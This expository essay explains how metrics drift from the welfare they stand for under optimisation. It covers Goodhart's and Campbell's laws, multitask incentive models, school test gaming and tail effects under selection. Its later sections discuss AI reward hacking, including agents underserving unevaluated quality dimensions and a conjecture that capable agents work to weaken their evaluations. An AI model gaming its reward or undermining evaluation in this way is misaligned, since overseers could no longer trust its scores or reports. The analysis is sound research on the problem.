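# How metrics drift away from the welfare they stand for when participants optimise them

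## The metric, the welfare it stands for, and the gap between them

A performance metric is a number that stands in for something harder to measure. Governments judge schools by test scores and police departments by the share of crimes they solve, and AI developers compare models by benchmark results. Such numbers can be good guides while little depends on them. Once money or rank depends on them, people and organisations that stand to gain change their behaviour, and the number can keep rising while the thing it stands for stalls or gets worse. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, and people who evaluate social programmes often call it Campbell's law.

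Around 1970, the schools of Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas, hired private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, using teaching machines and individual lessons. The contractors' fee depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions that would appear on the final test. A pupil who had memorised an answer scored higher without reading or calculating any better. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was higher scores on that one test.

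In cases like this the *designer* is whoever chooses the metric, what to disclose, the rewards and the audits. A *participant* is a person, organisation or AI system that the designer scores and that can change its behaviour in response. In Texarkana the participants were the contractors, although the pupils sat the test. The *metric*, M, is the measured quantity on which reward depends. *Welfare*, W, is the outcome the designer cares about, written as a function of what participants do. Anyone who defines W must specify whether participants' effort counts against it, because a reward that makes people work twice as hard for slightly better results can look like a success if effort is left out and a failure if it is included.

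*Gaming* is a change of behaviour that raises the metric without raising welfare, and *improvement* is a change that raises the metric by raising welfare. Neither term depends on motives or rules. The contractors were gaming even if they didn't break their contract, and explaining fractions well is improvement even if the teacher does it purely for the bonus. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who retold the Texarkana story in 1976, noted that people were still arguing about whether a contractor should be allowed to tutor pupils on similar questions from other tests, which presumably teaches both some arithmetic and some familiarity with the test.

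Much also depends on what participants can see. A *public score* comes from tests or rules they can see, and a *private score* comes from ones they cannot. The Texarkana contractors knew the final questions, so the final test gave a public score. A second test with questions they had never seen would have given a private score.

### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern claimed

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation by steering an intermediate quantity. Each chose the measure of the money supply that had until then had the most stable relationship with national income in money terms. Britain changed its system of monetary management in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart 1984, a reprint of the original paper) describes the experience that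 followed as "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, lists Goodhart's as the first reference to the law.

Goodhart based his remark on a comparison between different measures of money. The oil shock, a property boom and bust and sharply varying interest rates would have disturbed almost any economic relationship in 1973 and 1974. But in most countries, he recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018), the breakdown seemed most extreme for whichever measure the authorities had chosen as their target. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, since the oil shock hit the other measures too. It is still thin, and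 Goodhart acknowledges that he had only limited observations and meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line". He also noticed that authorities who have set a target want to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation when they see it.

A regularity that breaks down under policy can still have been real. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales in April predict weddings in June. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children without marrying. The economist Robert Lucas made a very similar argument about economic forecasting, known as the Lucas critique, but he also proposed a remedy. If a model includes people's likely reactions, its predictions may survive the change of policy. Steele considers Goodhart's version more pessimistic because it lacks that remedy.

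Goodhart's claim is about prediction. Campbell's, which he put forward as two pessimistic laws, goes further. The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator. The indicator also becomes more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor", as *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him. Police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved, gave him an example of each. A department under pressure could corrupt the statistic by not recording a complaint until it had solved the case. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. The clearance rate was then affecting how long people went to prison, and real burglars stayed free while their cases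 counted as closed. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

Neither man wrote the sentence most people quote as Goodhart's law. It comes from an anthropologist's study of the auditing of British universities, Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*, which says that a measure is no longer a good one once it has become a target. Strathern was adapting Hoskin (1996), *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, which says that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her next sentence, which is less famous, says more precisely that the more people come to expect a 2.1, the upper second-class degree, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances". Her complaint is that a grade nearly everyone gets cannot distinguish a strong student from an average one, which would be true even if every student had earned the grade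 honestly.

The famous wording of Goodhart's law is too strong as a universal rule. Dan Davies points out in *goodhart as epistemologist* that a thermostat both measures and targets temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of infections is likewise a good target for a campaign to eliminate smallpox. On this reading, Goodhart was warning against proxies for something that nobody can observe directly, and the lesson is to target the thing itself wherever possible. Davies adds in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* that Goodhart advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets as such.

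The argument holds against the slogan, but it helps a designer less than it seems to. A thermostat has no participants who could misreport the temperature, whereas the campaign's headquarters learns of smallpox infections only if someone reports them. A local official whose career depends on a low count can leave cases out of the records, much as the police did with complaints. Targeting the outcome removes the proxy but not the incentive to misreport. Davies accepts this, and treats gaming as a wider problem than the one Goodhart identified.

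### Four mechanisms, one of which needs a participant

A metric can also diverge from its goal when nobody is gaming it. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a designer who cannot act on the goal directly and so keeps only the cases that score above some threshold on the metric. They distinguish four ways this can go wrong.

- **Regressional.** The metric equals the goal plus random noise, so a designer who picks high scores also picks lucky ones. If welfare and noise both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a school that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points above it in welfare. No inexact metric escapes this.
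- **Extremal.** The relationship between metric and goal held over the ordinary range, and selection pushes cases outside it. An anemometer that reads too low in winds beyond its design tolerance is a poor guide to storm damage, however well it did in a breeze.
- **Causal.** The designer intervenes, and the intervention alters the relationship. A planner who sites windmills using a model of local wind speeds will find that enough windmills change the wind.
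- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with goals of its own, acts on its knowledge of the metric or on the reward attached to it. The standard story, possibly a legend, has the British authorities in India paying for dead cobras and people breeding cobras to collect the money.

Only the adversarial mechanism requires a participant who responds. Regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection alone, and a causal failure needs only a designer who intervenes. The same act can therefore fall into different classes. Manheim and Garrabrant call a teacher's alteration of grades causal when the teacher uses the grades to steer, and adversarial when someone else uses them to steer the teacher. A participant can also exploit the other three mechanisms, for instance by pushing its score into a range where the metric was never reliable.

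The distinction matters when inferring gaming from disappointing results, because noise alone would be enough to make last year's top-ranked hospital slip back this year. Goodhart's own comparison is open to the same doubt. Central banks had chosen the measure of money with the most stable record, and any best record is partly luck, so the chosen measure should have deteriorated more than the rest even if no bank or borrower had reacted to the target. The monetary evidence fits Goodhart's explanation but doesn't rule out luck.

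### An example with two activities

Suppose a school divides its time between teaching the subject and drilling pupils on likely test questions. One unit of teaching adds 3 to both welfare and the metric, while one unit of drilling adds 4 to the metric and nothing to welfare.

W = 3 × teaching

M = 3 × teaching + 4 × drilling

W leaves out the burden of the school's effort. As long as nobody drills, the two equations match, so a designer who tested the metric in such a period would find it exact even though the flaw is already there. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general case, in which the participant finds a cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the designer first looked, and starts to change it. How much a school will drill depends on how burdensome each activity is for it and on how strongly the designer rewards the score, neither of which appears in the two equations.

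They assume that M and W are in the same units, which is never true of raw data. Suppose a test's raw score is 40 + 6 × teaching + 8 × drilling. A school that does 10 units of teaching and no drilling gets 100 marks and produces 30 units of welfare. Subtracting welfare from marks gives 70, which is meaningless. If the exam board doubled all the marks, the difference would rise to 170 even if nobody behaved differently.

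To remedy this, the designer converts the score into the amount of welfare it would indicate if nobody gamed. Here that means subtracting 40 and halving the result, which gives M as defined above. M minus W is then zero for an honest school, and any excess is the amount by which the score overstates welfare. The designer has to fit the conversion to a time or a group in which nobody was gaming. If some schools were already drilling, M minus W will leave out part of the overstatement.

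### Three quantities that move separately

"The metric has stopped working" can refer to three things. The *metric–welfare gap* is M minus W. The *welfare loss from gaming* is welfare under honest behaviour minus welfare under gaming, and dividing this loss by welfare under honest behaviour gives the *Price of Gaming*. *Informativeness* is how well the metric still separates participants who produce more welfare from those who produce less. The table applies the two equations to a pair of schools, A and B. Its rows illustrate possible cases and are not predictions.

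| What the schools do | W (A, B) | M (A, B) | Gap (A, B) | Total welfare lost | Higher score goes to the better school? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teaches 10 units, B teaches 8, neither drills | 30, 24 | 30, 24 | 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Both add 5 units of drilling on top | 30, 24 | 50, 44 | 20, 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Both turn half their teaching into drilling | 15, 12 | 35, 28 | 20, 16 | 27 of 54 | Yes |
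| Only B adds 5 units of drilling on top | 30, 24 | 30, 44 | 0, 20 | 0 | No |

When both schools drill in extra time, every score is 20 points too high, but the pupils have lost nothing by this definition of W. (There would be a loss if W counted the effort of drilling.) A designer can still use the scores to tell which school is better, but not whether standards have risen since last year.

The third row shows the danger of watching only the scores. They have risen from 30 to 35 and from 24 to 28, and they still rank the schools correctly, but welfare has halved, a Price of Gaming of 50 per cent. School A's gap is 20, the same as in the row above, where no welfare was lost. The loss therefore can't be inferred from the size of the gap, and a ranking that still looks right is no assurance that either the gap or the loss is small.

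In the last row the average gap is 10, smaller than in the two rows above it, and no welfare has been lost yet. But a designer who closes the lower-scoring school will close the better one. Informativeness can also fall without gaming, as with Strathern's 2.1, when so many honest participants score near the top of the scale that it can no longer separate them.

The welfare loss compares gaming with what the same schools would do under the same metric if neither drilled, not with what they would do without a metric. Suppose that with no test and no reward, A would have taught only 4 units and B only 3, for a total welfare of 21. Total welfare in the third row is still 27, even with half the teaching turned into drilling. A designer who scrapped the test because of the drilling would therefore leave the pupils worse off.

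## Predicting which behaviour a rewarded metric will produce

A school that gains from a higher score still has to decide how much to teach and how much to drill. Economists predict such decisions with the multitask principal-agent model, in which a principal (here the designer) rewards an agent (here the participant) who divides effort among several activities that the principal cannot observe. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced the model with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the tests. A model with only one kind of effort can describe teachers working harder but not shifting their effort from one activity to another.

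### The linear multitask model

Let aᵢ be the amount of activity i, and let a be the list of these amounts. One unit of activity i adds fᵢ to welfare and gᵢ to the metric.

W = f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

M = g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + …

The participant receives a reward of s for each unit of the metric and bears an effort cost of |a|²/2, which is half the sum of the squared amounts. Squaring makes each further unit of an activity more burdensome than the one before. Going slightly beyond aᵢ costs aᵢ per unit and brings in s × gᵢ per unit, so the participant expands the activity until the two are equal:

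a = s·g

A participant who cares only about the reward chooses activities by how much they add to the metric, regardless of how they affect welfare.

To find the best reward strength, the designer has to count effort as well. *Net welfare* is W minus the effort cost. (The reward itself drops out, because the designer pays exactly what the participant receives.) With a = s·g, net welfare is s(f·g) − s²|g|²/2, which is highest at

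s = f·g / |g|²

and there equals (f·g)² / (2|g|²). A designer who could simply dictate effort would choose a = f and obtain |f|²/2. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the share of attainable net welfare that the metric can deliver:

(f·g)² / (|f|² |g|²) = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between f and g when both are drawn as arrows. If the arrows point the same way, the share is 1. If they are at right angles, rewarding the metric achieves nothing, so the best reward is zero. The arrows' lengths don't affect the share, because a designer who doubles all the marks can halve the reward per mark. The economist George Baker proposed the cosine as a measure of how well a metric matches its goal. Budde (2006) later squared it to give the share directly, in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*.

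In the two-activity example, f is (3, 0) and g is (3, 4). That makes f·g = 9, |f| = 3 and |g| = 5, so cos θ is 0.6 and θ is about 53 degrees.

| | Teaching, drilling | M | W | Effort cost | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest teaching at the best level | 3, 0 | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Rewarded metric, s = 1 | 3, 4 | 25 | 9 | 12.5 | −3.5 |
| Rewarded metric, s = 0.36 | 1.08, 1.44 | 9 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

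At s = 1 the pupils learn as much as they would from the best honest teaching, but the school also does 4 units of drilling, which imposes a burden of 8 and makes net welfare negative. The designer can do best with this metric by weakening the reward to s = 0.36. Welfare is then 1.62, or 36 per cent of the 4.5 reached under the best honest teaching, although the score is 9 in both cases.

The Price of Gaming compares the school with how it would perform at the same reward without drilling, so it accounts for only part of the missing 64 per cent. Without drilling, the school at s = 0.36 would still teach only 1.08 units, for a net welfare of 2.66. Drilling reduces that welfare by 1.04, a Price of Gaming of 39 per cent. The rest of the shortfall comes from the teaching that the designer gives up by keeping the reward weak.

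If the score also varies for reasons the school cannot control, a stronger reward makes pay more uncertain, and participants who dislike risk want compensation for it. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) gives the best reward strength in that case as f·g / (|g|² + rσ²), where r is the participant's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the score. If rσ² were 25 in the example, the best reward would fall from 0.36 to 0.18 and the attainable share from 36 to 18 per cent.

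Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, treats risk and distortion as separate properties of a metric. More questions or larger samples reduce the risk but do not change the distortion, θ. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), a study of contracts for the managers of car dealerships, found that firms appear to base the main bonus on the best available measure, judged by risk, distortion and how easily a manager could manipulate it.

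### A good track record does not reveal the angle

Designers often choose a metric because it has correlated well with the outcome they want. In the two-activity example, the correlation is perfect as long as no school drills, yet the angle θ is still 53 degrees. This is because the correlation depends on which activities varied between schools at the time, while θ depends on what each activity would add if a school did more of it, including activities no school has tried yet.

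Correlation can also make a good metric look bad. A short test that drilling cannot affect might correlate poorly with welfare, because luck decides much of the score, and still have an angle of zero. It would be the better metric to reward if participants don't much mind risk.

The correlation also does not have to fall once the reward begins. If schools differ only in how burdensome they find work in general, they all teach and drill in the same ratio of 3 to 4. W and M then remain perfectly correlated, and the score still ranks the schools correctly. But the slope changes, from 1 extra point of M per extra unit of welfare to about 2.8. *A general test for distortions in performance measures* uses this kind of change in the association between a measure and the organisation's true goal as evidence of distortion.

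### A test of the model in Pakistani schools

Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, tested the critics' fear in an 18-month randomised trial with 234 private schools in Pakistan. In the control schools, every teacher received a 5 per cent raise. In the other two groups, raises ranged from 0 to 10 per cent, based on the manager's rating of the teacher in one group and on pupils' progress in tests in the other. Teachers in both groups competed only with colleagues at their own school, for the same distribution of raises.

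A month after the contracts ended, the researchers gave pupils a separate test. Pupils under both kinds of performance pay scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than those in the control schools, and questions that rewarded memorisation did not account for the gain. The teachers paid by test results had therefore produced some real improvement. But they spent five times as much class time on test preparation and yelled at pupils more. Their pupils reported less love of learning and were more likely to want to change schools. Pupils whose teachers were paid by managers' ratings improved slightly in social and emotional development.

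The direction of this result fits the model. Both schemes rewarded academic work, but only one left teachers with no reason to protect anything else. The evidence of harm comes from pupils' answers to questionnaires, which are a less certain measure than a test. The comparison also limits the critics' case, since it counts against this particular metric and not against performance pay in general.

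To find out what the schemes rewarded, Andrabi and Brown asked teachers which actions would raise their pay, in effect asking them for g. Teachers also considered raises based on test scores less predictable than those based on managers' ratings, because so much besides their own effort affects a pupil's score. An objective metric can therefore carry more risk, as well as more distortion, than a subjective one. The results depended on the manager, and for the worst fifth of managers the researchers could not rule out that the ratings had no effect.

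### Scoring by a published rule

Computer scientists have studied the same problem for rules that classify people, such as a lender's rule for granting loans or a filter's rule for blocking spam. The field takes its name from *Strategic Classification*, a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. The designer publishes a rule, and participants respond by changing the features it uses. Much of this work treats every such response as manipulation. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) instead assume that participants can produce their features through several kinds of effort, some of which the designer wants, and ask which kinds a rule can bring about.

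If participants can convert the effort the designer wants into another effort that improves their features more, no rule will make them choose the wanted effort, because any incentive for it is a stronger incentive for the other. Suppose a school has a fixed number of hours, and each hour adds 3 points to the test score if spent on teaching and 4 if spent on drilling. A bonus, a pass mark and a league table based on that score all favour drilling.

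Adding a second feature to the metric can make teaching a better use of an hour than drilling. Suppose pupils must also explain their working, and an hour of teaching adds 2 points to the explanation mark while an hour of drilling adds none. Teaching is then the better use of an hour if a point for explanation counts for more than half as much as a point on the test. But suppose the school can also have pupils memorise model explanations, which adds 4 points to the test mark and 3 to the explanation mark per hour. Memorising then beats teaching on both features, so no positive weights will favour teaching, and the designer needs a feature that teaching improves more than memorising does.

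All these calculations require the designer to know what an activity causes. Suppose an inspectorate finds that schools that set more homework get better results. If homework produces learning, rewarding it leads to improvement. But it might be that well-run schools both set more homework and teach better, and then rewarding homework produces only more homework. Both explanations can fit the same records equally well, but a school that sets more homework to earn the reward is gaming the metric only under the second. Miller, Milli and Hardt argued more generally in 2020 that designing a rule that encourages improvement means solving a problem of causal inference. The numbers in f and g are also causal effects, so a correlation cannot supply them.

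### Reward hacking as an incomplete contract

A contract is incomplete if it leaves out circumstances or qualities that matter to the parties, usually because nobody can foresee or measure them all. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats the reward function of an AI system as an incomplete contract. The designer of a self-driving car can reward a fast arrival without speeding or crashing, but will find it much harder to reward making room for other drivers so that traffic flows. Training the car hard on what the designer can measure may make it worse at sharing the road. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system obtains a high score without achieving what its designer wanted. On this account, designers should expect reward hacking when they reward only part of an objective, so repairing one faulty reward may simply move the problem elsewhere.

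*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) formally models an AI agent that divides limited effort among N dimensions of quality, K of which the evaluation covers. The agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on whatever it has absorbed of the designer's goals. Only the absorbed goals give weight to the dimensions outside the evaluation, so the agent puts too little effort into them and welfare falls short of its maximum.

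Their more original claim concerns agents that use tools, such as a search engine or a program for running code. Each tool adds a dimension of quality (did the agent use it correctly?), and so does each pair of tools that work together (did the agent pass the right output from one to the other?). If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools at least 5,050. A developer who can evaluate five dimensions per tool covers at most 91 per cent of the dimensions with 10 tools, but at most 10 per cent with 100.

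| Claim by Wang and Huang | Status |
|---|---|
| Dimensions outside the evaluation get too little effort, and welfare suffers | Proof, valid if every dimension gets some effort |
| Coverage tends towards zero as the number of tools grows | Proof, given that a constant fraction of tool pairs interact and that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools |
| Distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a fixed level of coverage | Incomplete proof: it relies on a link between coverage and distortion that the earlier result does not establish |
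| Wider coverage and better-absorbed goals make each other more valuable | Intuitive argument only |
| Beyond some level of capability, agents put effort into making the evaluation less effective | Conjecture with partial analysis |
| Greater capability can then make the designer worse off | Conjecture |

The proviso about effort in the first row is needed because an agent might put all its effort into a single measured dimension that is also the one most worth pursuing, in which case there would be no distortion. The arithmetic behind the coverage result is sound, but its premise is questionable. If each new tool interacts with only a handful of others, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of tools, and evaluation can keep up. Coverage is also a poor guide to the size of the loss, since thousands of unmeasured interactions may hardly matter to the user while a single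 one could be critical.

Wang and Huang also reject using one evaluator to judge an agent's whole run, because a single score gives only one dimension of feedback. That objection does not follow from the multitask model. Welfare in their own set-up is a weighted sum, so a single score that weighted every dimension, including the interactions, as welfare does would have an angle of zero and cause no distortion. Whether anyone can build such an evaluator is a harder question.

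They identify a real advantage of AI over schools, which is that a developer can often compute how a reward model, the program that scores an AI system's outputs during training, responds to each dimension of quality, and so obtain g before deployment. They propose dividing the weight that drives the agent's behaviour on each dimension by the weight that dimension deserves. The ratios are useful for comparing dimensions. Contrary to their corollary, a ratio above 1 does not by itself imply too much effort, because when effort is limited, a heavily over-rewarded dimension can draw it away from a slightly over-rewarded one. They report no experiment, but suggest giving the same model more and more tools and checking whether quality declines on the dimensions that nobody evaluates.

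### Where the assumptions fail

The formula a = s·g applies when all activities are equally burdensome per unit. If drilling were twice as burdensome, the school would do half as much of it at any given reward, and the attainable share would rise from 36 to 53 per cent without any change in f or g. Doing one activity can also make another easier or harder. Budde considers a case in which the metric counts two activities equally but only one adds to welfare. The attainable share is a half if neither activity affects how burdensome the other is, but three quarters if doing one makes the other easier, because the designer would then want some of each anyway. The angle between f and g is a shortcut for judging how close the participant's actual choices come to the best ones, and the share ultimately depends on that closeness.

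Interaction between activities can also work against the designer. A school with a full timetable can drill only by teaching less, so gaming reduces learning as well as the net figure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when two activities compete like this, the best reward for the measured one falls, and may be zero even if the measurement is perfectly accurate.

The model assumes that both the reward and the effects of effort are linear. Holmstrom and Milgrom defend linear rewards with their earlier proof that such rewards are optimal when a participant adjusts effort continuously and can watch the results accumulate. They think this suits piece rates and commissions over a month to perhaps a year. A pass mark is not a linear reward, so *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead assumes that participants put in enough effort to pass with reasonably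 high probability and have no reason to do more. It also allows them to misunderstand the rule or the effects of their effort, in which case the designer has to predict their behaviour from what they believe about g. The effects of effort are probably not linear either, as when the tenth hour of drilling adds less than the first. In that case, estimates of f and g are reliable only near the behaviour that produced them.

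The assumption that participants care only for reward is the least realistic. With s at zero, the school in the model does no teaching at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume instead that people enjoy work up to a point and, without a bonus, will divide their time as the employer asks. Their example is a builder renovating a house, whose punctuality can be measured but whose care and courtesy cannot. In their model, any bonus for punctuality draws all the builder's attention away from care, so a fixed fee is best. The result is this extreme because they assume that the builder can switch attention freely between the two and that a job done without care is worthless.

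Some participants value what the metric misses. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, shows that a firm does best to hire managers who favour the poorly measured dimensions of performance, because it can then strongly reward the well-measured dimensions without causing managers to neglect the others. He offers this as an explanation for why some firms advertise environmental and social goals and hire chief executives who share them, but tie little of the executives' pay to those goals.

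A designer can also underestimate the reward. Kaarbøe and Olsen note that teachers may have reason to teach to the test even if their pay does not depend on the scores, because good scores suggest talent and can lead to a later raise or a different class. A school system that publishes scores "for information only" should not assume that s is zero.

### A procedure for designers

The model gives a designer three things to do before attaching a reward to a metric.

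1. List every activity that could raise M, including those that nobody has a reason to try yet. Participants are a good source, as the Pakistani teachers were.
2. Estimate what one more unit of each activity adds to M, what it adds to W, and how burdensome it is. The effect on M is often easy to find by changing the inputs and recalculating the score. The effect on W usually takes an experiment, because schools that drill a lot differ from other schools in many ways.
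3. Find the cheapest way to raise M. If it adds little or nothing to W, change the metric or make that activity harder before offering the reward.

A designer can run an experiment that randomly varies the relative rewards for different results. Schools then choose different mixes of activities for a reason unrelated to their pupils, so the designer can trace how those choices affect welfare. Statisticians call the random variation an instrument, and *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (2024) applies the technique to multitask problems with hidden effort.

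A simpler trial will do if the designer only wants to find the best reward strength. In the two-activity example, raising s from 0.1 to 0.2 raises W by 0.9 and M by 2.5, and dividing 0.9 by 2.5 gives the best strength, 0.36. The designer needs a trustworthy measurement of W but doesn't have to know what the schools are doing.

The trial covers only the activities that schools use during it. Suppose the designer settles on 0.36 and the schools later discover that staff can change pupils' wrong answers after the test. Each unit of this activity adds 5 to M and nothing to W, and is as burdensome as drilling. The score doubles from 9 to 18 and W stays at 3.24. The total burden of effort rises to 3.24 as well, so net welfare is zero.

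## Finding how hard a metric can be pushed before welfare falls

The school in the two-activity example could always do more of both, so a stronger reward always meant more learning. Real schools have limited hours, so suppose this one can do at most 5 units of teaching and drilling combined.

While s is low the limit makes no difference, and the school teaches 3s units and drills 4s as before. The total reaches 5 when s is 5/7, or about 0.71. Beyond that, the school can drill more only by teaching less. Moving a little time from teaching to drilling earns an extra s per unit, because drilling adds 4 to the metric and teaching adds 3. It also costs extra effort, equal to the difference between the two amounts. The school therefore moves time until drilling exceeds teaching by s. Since the two add up to 5,

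teaching = (5 − s)/2

| s | Teaching | Drilling | M | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 9 | 3.24 |
| 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.86 | 17.9 | 6.43 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 19 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

Past the turning point, every further point on the metric costs three points of welfare. A designer who watches only the score sees it rise all the way to 20, by which time the school has stopped teaching. There is one visible warning, which is that the score slows down abruptly, from 25 points per unit of s to half a point. (Net welfare, which counts effort, still peaks at s = 0.36, well before the hours run out.)

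Welfare would level off instead of falling if drilling took nothing away from teaching. If the timetable has room for 2 units of teaching and other staff do the drilling after hours, welfare rises to 6 and stays there, while the score keeps rising with every extra unit of drilling. A stronger reward wastes effort here, but it also harms the pupils when drilling and teaching share the same hours. The designer therefore needs to know whether drilling takes time from teaching before deciding how much a mistake would matter.

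### Rare, large errors

Welfare can also fall when nobody changes their behaviour but the designer selects more strictly. A foundation might fund only the schools with the highest scores, or an AI developer might generate many answers to a question and keep the one that scores best. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the metric as welfare plus the metric–welfare gap. They find that the effect of a higher selection threshold on the welfare of the selected candidates depends on the *tail* of this gap, meaning how quickly very large gaps become rare. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if further selection is useless and *strong* if it is harmful.

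Suppose schools' welfare varies evenly between 0 and 1, and two metrics each overstate it by 0.1 on average, regardless of how good the school is. With the first metric, the overstatement follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that it exceeds x is e^(−10x). With the second, it follows a power law, and the chance is (0.075/x)⁴ for any x above 0.075. An overstatement above 2 occurs in about one in 500 million schools with the first metric and one in 500,000 with the second.

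| Schools selected | Average welfare, exponential gap | Average welfare, power-law gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Top 3.5% | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Top 1% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Top one in a million | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Once the threshold is above 1, no school can pass on welfare alone. With the exponential gap, a school with a welfare of 0.9 is 2.7 times as likely to pass as one with 0.8, however high the threshold goes, so the average welfare of passing schools stays the same. With the power-law gap, the better school is 5 times as likely to pass a threshold of 1.1 but only 1.2 times as likely to pass a threshold of 3. Scores that high require unusually large gaps, which are equally likely at good and bad schools, so the selection approaches a random draw as the threshold rises.

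The second metric would look better in any ordinary trial. Its correlation with welfare across all schools is 0.99, against 0.94 for the first, and the designer picks better schools with it unless selecting fewer than about one in a thousand. A thick tail in welfare can help. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if welfare has a thicker tail than the gap, extreme scores mostly indicate extreme welfare, and the metric becomes more reliable as selection tightens.

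These calculations assume that the gap is unrelated to welfare, which is unlikely where participants are gaming the metric. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. When welfare and the gap both follow normal distributions and welfare varies more than the gap, average welfare keeps rising with the threshold, even though the correlation between metric and welfare among the selected fades to zero. The paper calls this outcome *benign*. If v is the variance of welfare, u the variance of the gap and c their covariance, raising a high threshold by one point raises average welfare by (v + c)/(v + u + 2c) points. With v = 4 and u = 1, that is 0.8 points if the two are unrelated, 0.71 if c is 1 and 1 if c is −1.

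The condition on the variances matters because with v = 1, u = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25, so welfare falls as the threshold rises. This could happen where the schools that drill most also teach least. The designer would have some warning, because the metric would correlate negatively with welfare even before any selection.

In their heavy-tailed case, however, candidates with low welfare are the most likely to have very large gaps, and selection drives average welfare down to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve the word "strong" for this, so the power-law example above is strong by the 2024 definition and weak by theirs. Surprisingly, welfare falls faster if the gap has a somewhat lighter tail, because an extreme gap is then even better evidence of very low welfare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, where welfare has no minimum and falls without limit. The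 gap in that case has the same mean and variance at every level of welfare, so a designer who checked both would not detect the problem.

It is mostly unknown whether real metrics have such tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that they arise in systems that change their own surroundings, and simulated a recommender whose suggestions shift its users' tastes. The metric underestimated this shift. Its correlation with welfare was 0.8, but of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one that scored highest on the metric produced a welfare of 986, while the best available was 56,539. They regard the simulation as only suggestive.

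### Running into a limit

Under selection, rare errors can make welfare fall. The school with 5 units of capacity has no such errors, and its welfare falls because it reaches a limit and has to change direction. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same thing happens in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error which actions bring more reward. They describe a policy, the system's rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each situation. Every possible policy is then a point in a solid with flat faces, and the true reward and the proxy (the metric) each increase steadily in a fixed direction.

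If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, training on the proxy at first increases the true reward as well. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can only move along it, in whichever direction still raises the proxy. Moving in that direction may lower the true reward. The direction changes again at each new face, so the true reward may start to fall at any of them.

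Karwowski and colleagues varied the environment, the true reward and the proxy across several kinds of small simulated task, such as crossing a grid. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. This shows that a fall is common but not inevitable, though the figure depends on how they generated the proxies and so is not an estimate for real systems.

They also derive a rule for stopping in time. It requires an upper limit on θ, the angle between the directions of welfare and the metric, g. The designer should stop as soon as

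(increase in M) / (distance moved) < |g| × sin θ

In the school example, distance is the straight-line change in teaching and drilling combined. The angle is 53 degrees, its sine is 0.8 and |g| is 5, so the threshold is 4. Until the hours run out, the school gains 5 points of M per unit of distance. Afterwards it gains 0.71, because moving an hour from teaching to drilling adds 4 points but loses 3. The rule therefore stops the school when the hours run out, at s = 0.71, which is where welfare peaks. It would stop the school there for any assumed angle above about 8 degrees. If the true angle were smaller than that, welfare would keep rising along the budget line, so there would be no fall in welfare to prevent.

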